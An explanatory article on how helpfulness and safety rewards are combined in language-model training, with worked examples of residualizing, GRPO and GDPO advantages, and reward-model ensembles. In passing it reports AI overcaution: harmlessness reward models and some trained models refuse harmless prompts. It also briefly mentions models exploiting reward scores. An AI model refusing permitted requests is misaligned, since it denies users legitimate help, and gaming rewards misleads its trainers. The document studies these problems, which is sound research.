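# Residualizing safety rewards against task rewards when combining training signals

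## How several training signals are combined into one score

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text. Developers then shape how the models answer in a second phase called post-training. Much of post-training uses rewards, which are numbers assigned to responses. The higher a response's reward, the harder training pushes the model toward answering that way. Developers usually want more than one thing from a response, so they compute more than one reward. A common pair is the task reward (h), which scores how well a response does what the user asked, and the safety reward (s), which is higher for more harmless responses.

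Ranking responses or training on them requires a single score, so the task reward and the safety reward must be combined. The simplest way is a weighted sum, w_h·h + w_s·s, where h is the task reward, s is the safety reward, and the weights w_h and w_s set how much each counts. When the two rewards rise and fall together, each partly repeats the other. One proposed remedy is residualizing, which subtracts the part of the safety reward that the task reward predicts before adding the two. Whether this is wise depends on where the scores come from and how training uses them.

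### Reward models

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, sets out the standard recipe built on that fact. A person reads a prompt x and two responses, and picks one. Call the chosen response y_c and the rejected one y_r. The reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt and a response. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a judge picks one item over another depends only on the gap between their scores. Training minimizes

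loss = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns the score gap into the probability the model gives to the human's choice. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the other, that probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. A 3 from a helpfulness model is therefore not comparable to a 3 from a separately trained safety model, which is a problem when adding the two. Rewards from other sources, such as a program that checks whether code passes its tests or a language model acting as judge, have their own scales.

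### What the score is for

The use that takes less compute is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses to a prompt, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. It doesn't change the underlying model. Only the order of the scores matters, so with a weighted sum, only the ratio of w_s to w_h affects which response is kept.

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model generates responses, a reward function scores them, and the training algorithm converts each score into an advantage, which is how much better or worse the response did than a baseline. As Lambert explains, a positive advantage makes the response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero doesn't change its probability.

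A reward model is only an approximation of human judgment, and a language model under enough pressure will drift toward text that scores well for the wrong reasons. The usual protection is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training then maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(trained model ‖ starting model).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the trained model's own responses, of the log of the ratio between the probability the trained model gives a response and the probability the starting model gives it. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they become less alike. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this difference. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, used 0.04.

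The best possible solution to this objective is the starting model's probability for each response, multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Doubling both weights in a combined reward therefore has the same effect as halving β. The relative weight of helpfulness and safety stays the same, and the model moves further from the starting model.

### Why helpfulness and safety get separate scores

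Sometimes a single score for helpfulness and safety would nearly be enough. For example, if someone asks whether they can fry rice that sat on the counter overnight, explaining why they should throw it away is both more helpful and safer than a cheerful but wrong answer.

Helpfulness and harmlessness rewards disagree on other requests. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, give the example of an everyday request involving an email. The reward model they trained on harmlessness comparisons treated the request as a privacy violation and scored a refusal above the informative answer, while the one they trained on helpfulness comparisons scored the informative answer higher.

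Researchers have collected helpfulness and harmlessness judgments separately since at least 2022, when Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some crowdworkers asked a model for ordinary help and picked the better of two replies, while others tried to provoke it and picked the more harmful reply. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other, which means that responses often ranked in opposite orders under the two standards.

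Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, went a step further and had annotators rank the same pair of responses on each criterion independently, which spared them from having to settle the trade-off in their heads. (They then treated safety as a limit to respect during training, not as a term to add.)

A developer could instead train one reward model on both kinds of comparison, which avoids having to combine separate scores. The evidence on how well this works is mixed. Bai and colleagues found that models trained on the mixture could learn from both kinds, and that larger models did this better. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models on Anthropic's data and found that the mixed ones frequently did worse than those trained on only one kind. Their models came from the small GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, so size may explain much of the disagreement.

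Their specialists also had serious faults. On XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, the harmlessness models were right in about 99% of the comparisons that called for a refusal but only about 6% of those that called for an answer. Such a score comes close to measuring refusal. Training on it alone would be a mistake, and experiments support this. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models only on a judge model's probability of safety. On Llama, the success rate of attacks from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell to 4% and 15%, but all 15 saved versions of the model lost to the starting model on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instruction-following. Adding a helpfulness reward on benign and general prompts raised the Llama win rates to 59% and 53%, while Qwen stayed below its starting point. Attack success stayed at or under the safety-only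 level in three of the four runs.

### Correlation and slope in five responses

Take the rice question again and suppose that two reward models score five answers to it from 1 to 5. The scores are invented.

| Answer | h | s |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to give advice on food safety | 1 | 5 |
| "Yes, frying makes it safe" | 2 | 1 |
| "No, throw it away" | 3 | 4 |
| No, because bacteria in rice can leave a toxin that survives frying | 4 | 5 |
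| The same, plus how to cool and store rice next time | 5 | 5 |

The average h is 3 and the average s is 4. Covariance measures whether the two scores tend to be above or below their averages together. To compute it, we multiply each answer's difference from the average h by its difference from the average s. The products are −2, 3, 0, 1 and 2, which add up to 4. Dividing by one less than the number of answers gives a covariance of 1. The covariance is positive, so the scores tend to rise together, but its size depends on the units. Multiplying every safety score by ten would raise the covariance to 10.

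Correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. The division removes the units and puts the result on a scale from −1 to 1. Here the correlation is 1 / (1.58 × 1.73), or about 0.37.

Residualizing uses the regression slope, b = Cov(s, h) / Var(h). The variance of h is 2.5, so b is 0.4, and the best-fitting line predicts that an answer one point more helpful will be 0.4 points safer. The line passes through the average of both scores. It predicts a safety score of 3.6 for the "frying makes it safe" answer, which actually got 1, and 3.2 for the refusal, which got 5. The gaps (actual minus predicted), −2.6 and +1.8, are the part of the safety reward that helpfulness does not predict. When both scores have a variance of one, the slope equals the correlation.

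The slope depends on which responses are included. Removing the refusal from the table raises the correlation from 0.37 to 0.89 and the slope from 0.4 to 1.3. Pooling responses to different prompts can also change the slope. The within-prompt correlation is the most relevant to the training methods described next, because they compare responses to the same prompt.

### From scores to advantages: GRPO and GDPO

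Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, samples a group of responses to one prompt and uses the group's own average as the baseline. With two rewards, the common practice is to add first and normalize afterwards. For response i in the group,

r_i = w_h·h_i + w_s·s_i

A_i = ( r_i − mean(r) ) / std(r),

where A_i is the advantage and the mean and standard deviation run over the group.

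Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, object that this order throws away detail. Take two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one response fails both checks and the other passes one, GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second response passes both checks, the advantages are exactly the same, though it did twice as well. Their alternative, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalizes each reward within the group and then adds:

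A_i = w_h·( h_i − mean(h) ) / std(h) + w_s·( s_i − mean(s) ) / std(s).

The second case now gives −1.41 and 1.41. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch so that they do not grow with the number of rewards.

The order of operations also decides how much the units matter. These are the advantages for the five rice answers with both weights set to 1, leaving out GDPO's batch step:

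| Answer | GRPO | GRPO, safety scores divided by 10 | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | −0.37 | −1.15 | −0.69 |
| "Frying makes it safe" | −1.46 | −0.79 | −2.36 |
| "Throw it away" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Explains the toxin | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1.21 |
| Explains, plus storage | 1.10 | 1.27 | 1.84 |

Under GRPO, shrinking the safety scale makes the refusal score lower than the dangerous answer. A developer could undo this by raising the safety weight w_s tenfold, but would have to notice the problem first. GDPO gives the same result on either scale.

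The drawback of that immunity is that GDPO gives a larger weight to a reward that barely varies on a prompt. Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju (2026) show in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that GDPO in effect divides each reward's weight by that reward's standard deviation on the prompt. They worked with rewards for accuracy, format and length, but the algebra holds for any reward. On a harmless request, safety scores might range from 0.97 to 0.99, and GDPO would stretch those differences to the same spread as in a group containing a dangerous answer.

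GDPO also doesn't help when two equally weighted rewards are exact opposites. If three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, each reward's normalized values are non-zero, but they cancel when added, so every advantage is zero. Liu and colleagues give this example but expect GDPO to produce non-zero advantages.

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on tool use, mathematics and coding, using rewards for correctness, format, length and bugs. GDPO did better throughout, with gains of up to 6.3% in accuracy on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. None of the rewards was for safety, although they list safety among the human preferences that models are now expected to meet.

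### The question of overlap

Normalizing puts rewards on the same scale but does not remove the correlation between them. In the rice example, helpfulness and safety still have a correlation of 0.37 after GDPO standardizes them. Should the part of the safety reward that the task reward predicts be subtracted before the two are combined?

Without the subtraction, safety may count twice, because whatever the two rewards share enters the sum through both h and s. Even a carefully chosen w_s may then give safety more influence than the developer intended. Olaleye and colleagues raise this concern about their own rewards and address it with whitening, a transformation that makes all the rewards uncorrelated at once. They add that whether the overlap is a distortion depends on what the weights are meant to apply to.

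The opposite worry is that subtracting the part of the safety score that helpfulness predicts discards information about safety. The answer that explains the toxin is helpful largely because it keeps someone from getting ill, so the subtracted part of its safety score may be as much about safety as the rest.

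## What residualizing does to a weighted sum

In a weighted sum, residualizing the safety reward has one effect: it changes the weight on the task reward. To see this, replace s with s − b·h and collect the terms that contain h:

w_h·h + w_s·(s − b·h) = (w_h − w_s·b)·h + w_s·s.

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the original scores, h and s. Their coefficients, or effective weights, are w_h − w_s·b for helpfulness and w_s for safety, so the safety weight is unchanged.

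A developer would normally subtract the regression line's intercept too. The intercept is the same for every response, so subtracting it doesn't change which response best-of-N picks or the advantages in GRPO. The rest is algebra, so it holds for any pair of rewards, including safety rewards, and for any value of b, even a badly measured one.

### Positive slopes

The slope in the rice example was 0.4. With both weights set to 1, residualizing lowers the weight on helpfulness to 0.6 and leaves the weight on safety at 1.

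| Answer | Plain sum | Residualized sum | GRPO advantage, plain | GRPO advantage, residualized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | 6 | 5.6 | −0.37 | −0.09 |
| "Frying makes it safe" | 3 | 2.2 | −1.46 | −1.59 |
| "Throw it away" | 7 | 5.8 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Explains the toxin | 9 | 7.4 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Explains, plus storage | 10 | 8.0 | 1.10 | 0.97 |

The order of the answers stays the same, but training would now barely discourage the refusal, and the storage advice earns less.

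Residualizing safety against helpfulness lowers the weight on helpfulness and leaves the weight on safety unchanged, so safety gains relative influence. This is awkward for anyone who residualized because safety seemed to count twice. Suppose both scores have unit variance, both weights are 1 and the correlation between the scores is 0.5. The plain sum has a correlation of 0.87 with each score. After residualizing, the total's correlation is 0.94 with safety and 0.76 with helpfulness.

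The subtraction stops the safety term from rising and falling with helpfulness. In the plain sum, a response that is one point more helpful scores w_h + w_s·b points higher on average, because it tends to be safer as well. Residualizing changes that average difference to w_h. A developer who wants w_h to describe the whole difference has a reason to residualize. If the developer meant w_h and w_s to set how much a point on each original score counts, the correlation needs no correction, as Olaleye and colleagues note in their discussion of what reward weights mean.

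If w_s·b is larger than w_h, the effective weight on helpfulness becomes negative. For example, the four rice answers that remain without the refusal give a slope of 1.3, so with both weights set to 1, the effective weight on helpfulness is −0.3. The answer that explains the toxin then scores 3.8, while the one that also covers storage scores 3.5, although the two are equally safe and the longer one is more helpful. If the developer applies this slope to a new batch that contains the refusal, the refusal gets the highest score, 4.7.

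If both scores have unit variance and equal weights, the effective weight on helpfulness can't turn negative, because the slope is then the correlation, which cannot exceed 1. It turned negative here because the safety scores of the four answers vary more than their helpfulness scores. Standardizing both scores first gives some protection, but a developer who then rescales the residual to unit variance loses part of it. With equal weights, the effective weight on helpfulness then turns negative once the correlation passes 0.71.

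### When the more helpful response is less safe

A negative slope b means more helpful responses tend to be less safe. Subtracting b·h then adds a positive multiple of h, so residualizing raises the weight on helpfulness.

Suppose that both scores have unit variance, their correlation is −0.5 and both weights are 1. Equal weights are realistic, since *ORPG* (2026), a paper on training with several objectives, lists weights of 1 and 1 for training a small Qwen model on helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose also that a risky request gets two responses. Response A is detailed and harmful, with h = 2 and s = −1.5. Response B is partial and safe, with h = 0.5 and s = 0.5.

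The plain sum gives A a total of 0.5 and B a total of 1.0, so B ranks higher. Residualizing reverses the order. The regression line predicts a safety score of −1 for A, because responses as helpful as A tend to be harmful. A's actual score of −1.5 is only 0.5 below that, so its residual is −0.5. For B, the line predicts −0.25, and the residual is 0.75. Adding helpfulness to the residuals gives A a total of 1.5 and B a total of 1.25.

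Residualizing removes two-thirds of A's safety penalty because other helpful responses were harmful too. It raises the effective weight on helpfulness to 1.5 and leaves the weight on safety at 1. Across all the responses, the total's correlation with safety falls from 0.5 to 0.19, and its correlation with helpfulness rises from 0.5 to 0.76.

A still wins when the residual is rescaled to have the same spread as the original safety score. The residual's variance is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, so dividing by its standard deviation, 0.87, restores unit variance. The residuals become −0.58 and 0.87, and the totals become 1.42 for A and 1.37 for B, a narrower gap than before. In this example, A beats B whenever helpfulness has more than 4/3 the weight of safety. The unscaled residual gives helpfulness that much weight at any correlation below −0.33, and the rescaled one does at correlations between about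 −0.43 and −0.90.

Which response should win is a value judgment. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2024) ranks safe and helpful responses first, then safe but unhelpful ones, then harmful ones that are of little use, and harmful, exhaustive ones last. Under that ranking, B should beat A, as it does in the plain sum.

A can win because a weighted sum lets a high score on one term offset a low score on another. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes this weakness in a reward that combined correctness with several other terms. The model earned points for grounding an answer whether or not the answer was correct. Those were not safety rewards, but the same arithmetic applies here. In the plain sum, A gets 2 points for helpfulness despite the harm, and after residualizing it gets 3.

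### Subtracting in the other direction

Nothing in the correlation itself dictates that safety should be the score to adjust. A developer could equally subtract from helpfulness whatever safety predicts. The slope for that regression is c = Cov(s, h) / Var(s), and the total becomes

w_h·(h − c·s) + w_s·s = w_h·h + (w_s − w_h·c)·s.

Now only the weight on safety changes. With a correlation of −0.5, safety has a weight of 1.5 and helpfulness has a weight of 1, so B leads by far more than it did under the plain sum.

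| How the scores are combined | Effective weight on h | Effective weight on s | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Subtract from s what h predicts | 1.50 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| The same, with the residual rescaled | 1.58 | 1.15 | 1.42 | 1.37 |
| Subtract from h what s predicts | 1 | 1.50 | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| Do both at once | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

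Adjusting either score alone leaves two terms with zero correlation, but the two choices rank the responses differently. To describe the reward fully, the developer therefore has to say which score kept the shared part, as well as that the correlation was removed.

Residualizing each reward against the other leaves the ranking unchanged if the two have equal weights and unit variances, because it multiplies every total by the same number, 1.5 in this case. It also reverses the sign of their correlation, here from −0.5 to 0.5. Wurm and Fisicaro (2014), to whom a reviewer once suggested the procedure, point out this reversal in *What residualizing predictors in regression analyses does*, which examines residualizing in psychology.

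With more than two rewards, a developer might list them and residualize each one against all those before it. The result then depends on the order of the list. Rescaling each residual to unit variance makes this procedure Cholesky whitening. Olaleye and colleagues chose a symmetric form of whitening, whose result doesn't depend on the order.

### If the weights are tuned afterwards

So far the developer has kept the same weights before and after residualizing. But developers often tune the weights, trying several settings and keeping the one that produces the best model. If they do this after residualizing, the subtraction doesn't change which models they can find.

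Suppose the best combination of the original scores has weights u_h and u_s. A developer working with the residual can reproduce it by setting w_s = u_s and w_h = u_h + u_s·b. In the A and B example, a weight of 0.5 on helpfulness and 1 on the residual gives totals of 0.5 and 1.0, the same as in the plain sum. Any weighted sum of one pair of scores can be written as a weighted sum of the other pair, so a complete search over weights reaches the same best reward either way.

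Statisticians know a closely related result as the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, after a 1933 paper by Ragnar Frisch and Frederick Waugh and a 1963 paper by Michael Lovell. Suppose that people give each response an overall rating y, and a developer uses least squares to find the weights on h and s that best predict y. Least squares picks the weights that make the sum of squared prediction errors as small as possible. Under the theorem, the weight it puts on s is the same as the one from this two-step procedure:

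1. Regress s on h and keep the residuals.
2. Regress y on those residuals alone.

A regression on both scores already bases the safety weight on the part of s that h does not predict, so residualizing s beforehand repeats that step. Ding (2020), in *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors*, stresses that the result is pure linear algebra and needs no assumption about how the data arose. He adds that statisticians have known it since a 1907 paper by Udny Yule.

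The weight on h does change. *Unraveling Residualization* (García García, Salmerón Gómez and García García, 2024) gives the formula. In the notation used here, if the fit on the original scores has weights w_h and w_s, the fit on h and the residual has weights w_h + w_s·b and w_s. The added w_s·b exactly offsets what the subtraction removes, so the predictions of y are identical.

Wurm and Fisicaro show this with data on reading times. Ten people each read seven sentences, and the researchers predicted reading time in seconds from the number of words and the number of new arguments (roughly, the things a sentence mentions for the first time). The two predictors have a correlation of 0.70.

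| Predictors used | Seconds per word | Seconds per new argument |
|---|---|---|
| Both as measured | 0.317 | 0.664 |
| Words residualized | 0.317 | 1.512 |
| New arguments residualized | 0.437 | 0.664 |

In each case, the residualized predictor keeps its coefficient and the other predictor's coefficient changes. All three versions of the model explain the same share of the variation. Wurm and Fisicaro found that many psychologists expected the residualized predictor's coefficient to change and the other to stay the same. Some had residualized a variable to find its "true" effect, got the same coefficient as before, and took the match as confirmation.

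Wurm and Fisicaro conclude that residualizing is not a useful remedy for correlated predictors, but García García and colleagues defend it. They model the interest rates on US Treasury bonds using a short-term and a medium-term component whose correlation is −0.99. For January 1985, residualizing the medium-term component changed the short-term coefficient from 14.35 to −6.54, and they consider the negative sign economically sensible. The medium-term coefficient stayed at 30.93, and the share of variation explained stayed at 98.34%.

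They disagree about how to interpret a coefficient, which matters to a researcher who wants to explain interest rates or reading times. A language model in training receives only the total, and both papers agree that residualizing doesn't change the fitted total. García García and colleagues add that researchers should residualize a variable only if they can interpret the result, a condition that is useful for safety rewards. A residualized safety score measures how much safer a response is than others of similar helpfulness. That could help when comparing two models, but it is a poor guide to whether response A is dangerous, because A's residual of −0.5 mostly reflects the responses it is compared with.

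### Limits on the search

The equivalence depends on a search that can reach every combination of weights, but developers normally try only positive ones. If the slope is −0.5, positive weights on h and the residual always produce an effective helpfulness weight of at least half the safety weight. A developer who wanted safety to count three times as much as helpfulness could not find that setting this way, but could find it easily with the original scores. If the slope is positive, positive weights on h and the residual cover every positive combination of the original scores, plus some that penalize helpfulness.

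Penalties on large weights also break the equivalence. Ridge regression adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. To produce h + s from the original scores, a developer needs weights of 1 and 1, whose squares sum to 2. With the residual and a slope of −0.5, the same total needs weights of 0.5 and 1, whose squares sum to 1.25. The penalty therefore pulls the two fits toward different totals. The predictions of ridge regression and the lasso, a similar method, can change when someone re-expresses the same inputs, which *Fitted value shrinkage* (2023) identifies as a general weakness of both.

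A developer who residualizes and then reuses the old weights without searching for new ones gets the full shift in the weight on helpfulness. So does a developer who picks round numbers like 1 and 1 and never revisits them.

### Rule-Based Rewards

A system that OpenAI published in 2024 shows how fitting can deal with overlap in actual safety training. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, began with a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, none of which involved requests for unsafe content. To this score they added a set of safety features:

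R_total = R_helpful + w_1·φ_1 + w_2·φ_2 + … + w_N·φ_N.

Most features (φ) are a grader language model's estimates of the probability that a simple statement about the response is true, such as that it contains a short apology or uses judgmental language. Five more features give the probability that the response belongs to an overall class, from ideal to disallowed. There are 18 to 23 features in all, depending on whether the right response to a prompt is to comply, refuse briefly or decline with empathy.

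To find the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. One was ideal, one was unacceptable and the others had lesser faults, such as a refusal that lectures the user. Their written policy determined which response should rank above which. For each pair in which response a should beat response b, the loss was

max( 0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a) ).

This is zero only if a's total is at least one point higher than b's. Because R_total includes the helpfulness score, the fit accounts for its contribution. If helpfulness alone puts the better response one point ahead, the safety features don't need to add anything, but if it puts the worse response two points ahead, they must shift the difference by three points. Shared variation therefore affects the fitted weights without having to be subtracted.

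The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem does not apply exactly, for two reasons. First, Mu and colleagues fixed the weight on helpfulness at 1 and fitted only the others. If they had residualized each feature against the helpfulness score, the effective weight on helpfulness would have been 1 minus the sum of each feature's weight times its slope, with no free weight to bring it back to 1. They could still have reached many of the same rankings, but with all the scores stretched or shrunk, which matters for the one-point margin in the loss and for the balance between the reward and the KL penalty during reinforcement learning. Second, they used weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero much as ridge regression does. They chose the strongest setting that did not increase ranking errors on held-out data, so the decay probably had little effect on the order of the responses.

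On prompts that called for a refusal, the helpfulness score alone did not separate perfect refusals from clumsy ones or from responses with disallowed content. The fitted total ranked the three correctly. Human evaluators found that, after reinforcement learning, the model trained with fitted rules produced disallowed content in about 3% of its responses and refused about 3% of harmless prompts. A model trained on human safety comparisons produced no disallowed content but refused about 15% of harmless prompts. The helpfulness-only model produced disallowed content in about 6% of its responses and refused about 2% of harmless prompts.

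Those figures compare whole training methods, so they are weak evidence about the value of fitting the weights. Two smaller experiments give more direct evidence. In one, Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand, spacing the classes evenly from 1 for ideal to −1 for disallowed, and also tried a version ten times as strong. The hand-set weights generally led to more unnecessary refusals than the fitted ones, though they could also make the model safer. In the other, they removed the helpfulness score from safety-related prompts, and unnecessary refusals rose slightly. One would expect a rise from lowering the weight on helpfulness, which residualizing also does when the slope is positive. However, none of their runs used residualized features.

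### Cases the identity does not cover

The reweighting identity assumes that the developer subtracts the same multiple of h for every response and puts the result directly into a sum. Some designs don't meet these conditions.

If the slope differs from prompt to prompt, the responses to any one prompt still receive a weighted sum of h and s, but the effective weight on helpfulness changes with the prompt, so no single pair of weights can reproduce the whole training signal. GDPO makes the weights vary across prompts even with a single slope, because it divides the residual by its standard deviation on each prompt.

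A developer might also replace the straight line with a curve f(h), if safety rises with helpfulness up to a point and then falls. The total becomes w_h·h − w_s·f(h) + w_s·s. An extra point of helpfulness now adds more to the total at some levels of helpfulness than at others, and at some levels it may reduce the total. Two equally helpful responses still rank by safety alone, as they do in the plain sum.

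Clipping, which replaces extreme values with a fixed limit, has a different effect. If every residual below −2 becomes −2, then of two responses past that limit, the more helpful one gets the higher combined score no matter how much more harmful it is. The safety score at which a response reaches the limit also depends on its helpfulness. With standardized scores and a slope of −0.5, a response with helpfulness h = 0 reaches it at a safety score of s = −2, but a response with h = 2 reaches it only at s = −3.

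Some rewards are not sums. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's later design, which gives a truly unsafe response zero reward however helpful it is, and Zhang and colleagues multiply a safety term by a helpfulness term. Replacing the safety score with a residual in rules like these is not equivalent to changing the weights. It would also undermine the rules, because a safety score of zero in OpenAI's design means the response is unsafe, while a residual of zero means only that the response is as safe as its helpfulness predicts.

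## When shared variation is double-counting and when it is real safety information

Double-counting means giving one consideration more influence than the developer intended because more than one reward contains it. The case for residualizing the safety reward is that adding correlated rewards does exactly this. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. The task reward and the safety reward are correlated.
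2. The variation they share therefore enters the weighted sum twice.
3. The developer did not choose the weights with that in mind.
4. So the developer should subtract the shared part from the safety reward before adding.

Developers do reason this way. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, describe training LongCat-Flash, a language model from the Chinese company Meituan. They warn that adding two rewards with overlapping information can count the same variation twice. They applied this reasoning to rewards for things like correctness, writing quality and length, not safety, and they chose whitening over residualizing.

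Anyone can check the first step by computing a correlation. The second step is true in one sense. If two scores have unit variance and correlation ρ, their sum has variance 2 + 2ρ, where 2ρ is the cross term. At ρ = 0.5 the variance is 3, compared with 2 for uncorrelated scores. Olaleye and colleagues calculate that in their tool-use experiments, cross terms would make up 34%, 49% and 57% of the variance of a plain sum of two, three and four rewards, respectively.

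Shared variation can make a total more variable without anything being counted twice. If a couple's salaries both rise in good years and fall in bad ones, their joint income varies more than if the salaries were unrelated, but adding them still counts every pound once.

Whether anything has been counted twice depends on why the scores are correlated. The answer differs across three simple models, even though each can produce any correlation between 0 and 1. The numbers in the models are invented, and the algebra applies to any rewards, including safety rewards.

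### Two noisy measures of one quality

Suppose that the two scores, despite their names, measure the same thing. Perhaps both reward models mostly track whether a response is good in a general way. Call that quality q, and write

h = q + e₁ and s = q + e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are the errors of the two measures. Let q have a variance of 1, and let the errors be independent of q and of each other, with a variance of 0.25 each. Both scores then have a variance of 1.25, and their covariance is 1, so the slope is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. The residual is

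s − 0.8h = 0.2q + e₂ − 0.8e₁.

The subtraction removes four-fifths of the quality from the safety score and brings in most of the error from the helpfulness score.

| Score | What it contains | Share of variance due to quality |
|---|---|---|
| h or s alone | q + one error | 80% |
| Residual alone | 0.2q − 0.8e₁ + e₂ | 9% |
| Plain sum | 2q + e₁ + e₂ | 89% |
| Residualized sum | 1.2q + 0.2e₁ + e₂ | 85% |

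Here the residual is almost entirely noise, not a measure of pure safety. Counting quality twice improves the plain sum, because the quality adds up while the errors partly cancel. It also doesn't distort the ranking, because the sum contains no other signal for quality to outweigh.

That changes when a third reward is added. Suppose the developer adds a brevity score and wants quality and brevity to count equally. With all three weights set to 1, quality counts twice as much as brevity, which is double-counting in the full sense. Residualizing helps by reducing the weight on quality from 2 to 1.2. Halving the weights on h and s works better because it reduces the weight on quality to exactly 1, and the noise variance per unit of quality is 0.125, compared with 0.18 for the residualized version.

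*CorrGRPO* (2026), a variant of GRPO, also deals with redundancy without subtracting one reward from another. It divides the combined reward by a number that grows with the correlation between the two rewards, so rewarding the same thing twice does not double the advantage. The two rewards keep equal weights. The experiment used two rewards for code: whether a program runs and whether it passes all its tests. As training raised the pass rate from about 0.36 to 0.54, the correlation generally rose even though the reward definitions stayed the same, because more of the programs that ran also passed.

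Bai, Liu and colleagues propose a diagnostic that treats correlation between rewards as a loss. For two rewards, one of its factors is 1 / (1 + |ρ|), which is 1 when the rewards are uncorrelated and 0.56 for the two measures above. Yet those measures are worth adding because both track the same quality.

### When the measures share their errors

Adding two measures has no benefit if their errors are identical. If e₁ and e₂ are both equal to e, the plain sum is 2q + 2e, quality explains 80% of its variance, and the developer didn't need the second reward model. The residual is zero for every response.

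Real measures fall in between. A formula from survey statistics says that k measures whose errors have an average correlation of r are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

independent measures. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine language models from seven families. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A judge was wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators.

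The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, while the expected number for independent judges would have been less than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94% by majority vote.

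These are correlations between errors, and Kohli needed the human labels to compute them. The correlation between the judges' raw votes would have been a poor substitute, since accurate judges also agree with each other. A developer who has only h and s can compute only the raw correlation between them.

More sophisticated weighting did little to recover the lost independence. Even with access to the correct answers, the standard methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) reports a similar result for five reward models choosing among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The five models together chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than one model did. No weighting rule clearly beat the plain average, not even one based on how the models' errors varied together. The model writing the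 answers solved only about 3% of the problems, so small differences between the rules could easily have gone unnoticed.

Older evidence shows what shared mistakes look like in reward models trained on human preferences. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five small language models that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each five times as a reward model. When they used the largest reward models to pick the best of several summaries, a single reward model's choices beat the starting model's output 85.3% of the time. Averaging five reward models that shared a pretrained model raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretrained models raised it to 90%.

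Averaging the five reward models did not remove the biases they shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat model on the averaged helpfulness reward, about half its answers were lists. In the human preference data, about 8% of answers were lists, and people had preferred them no more often than they had rejected them. Adding more reward models would not have helped. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, training on it converges to whatever the members' average reward favors, including any bias they share.

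Neither experiment used safety rewards, but a helpfulness model and a safety model fine-tuned from the same base model could plausibly share a bias toward lists. Their scores would then be correlated for a reason unrelated to helpfulness or safety. Suppose the scores are h = H + c and s = S + c, where H is true helpfulness, S is true safety, and c is the effect of the shared bias. All three are independent. H and S each have a variance of 1, and c has a variance of 0.5.

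The plain sum is H + S + 2c, where H is helpfulness, S is safety and c is the liking for lists that both scores share. Half of the sum's variance comes from c. The slope of the safety score on the helpfulness score is one-third, so residualizing gives 0.67H + S + 1.67c. The liking for lists still accounts for 49% of the variance, and helpfulness has lost a third of its weight. Residualizing barely reduces this double-counting because the helpfulness score still contains the error. To remove it, the developer would have to measure the lists and subtract their effect from both scores.

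### Evidence that arrives twice

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants to estimate a number from several signals. The signals were independent in one version of the task, while in the other, one signal had also fed into the rest, as when several newspapers rewrite the same agency report. Many participants treated the correlated signals as if they were independent, so the repeated signal had too much influence on their estimates.

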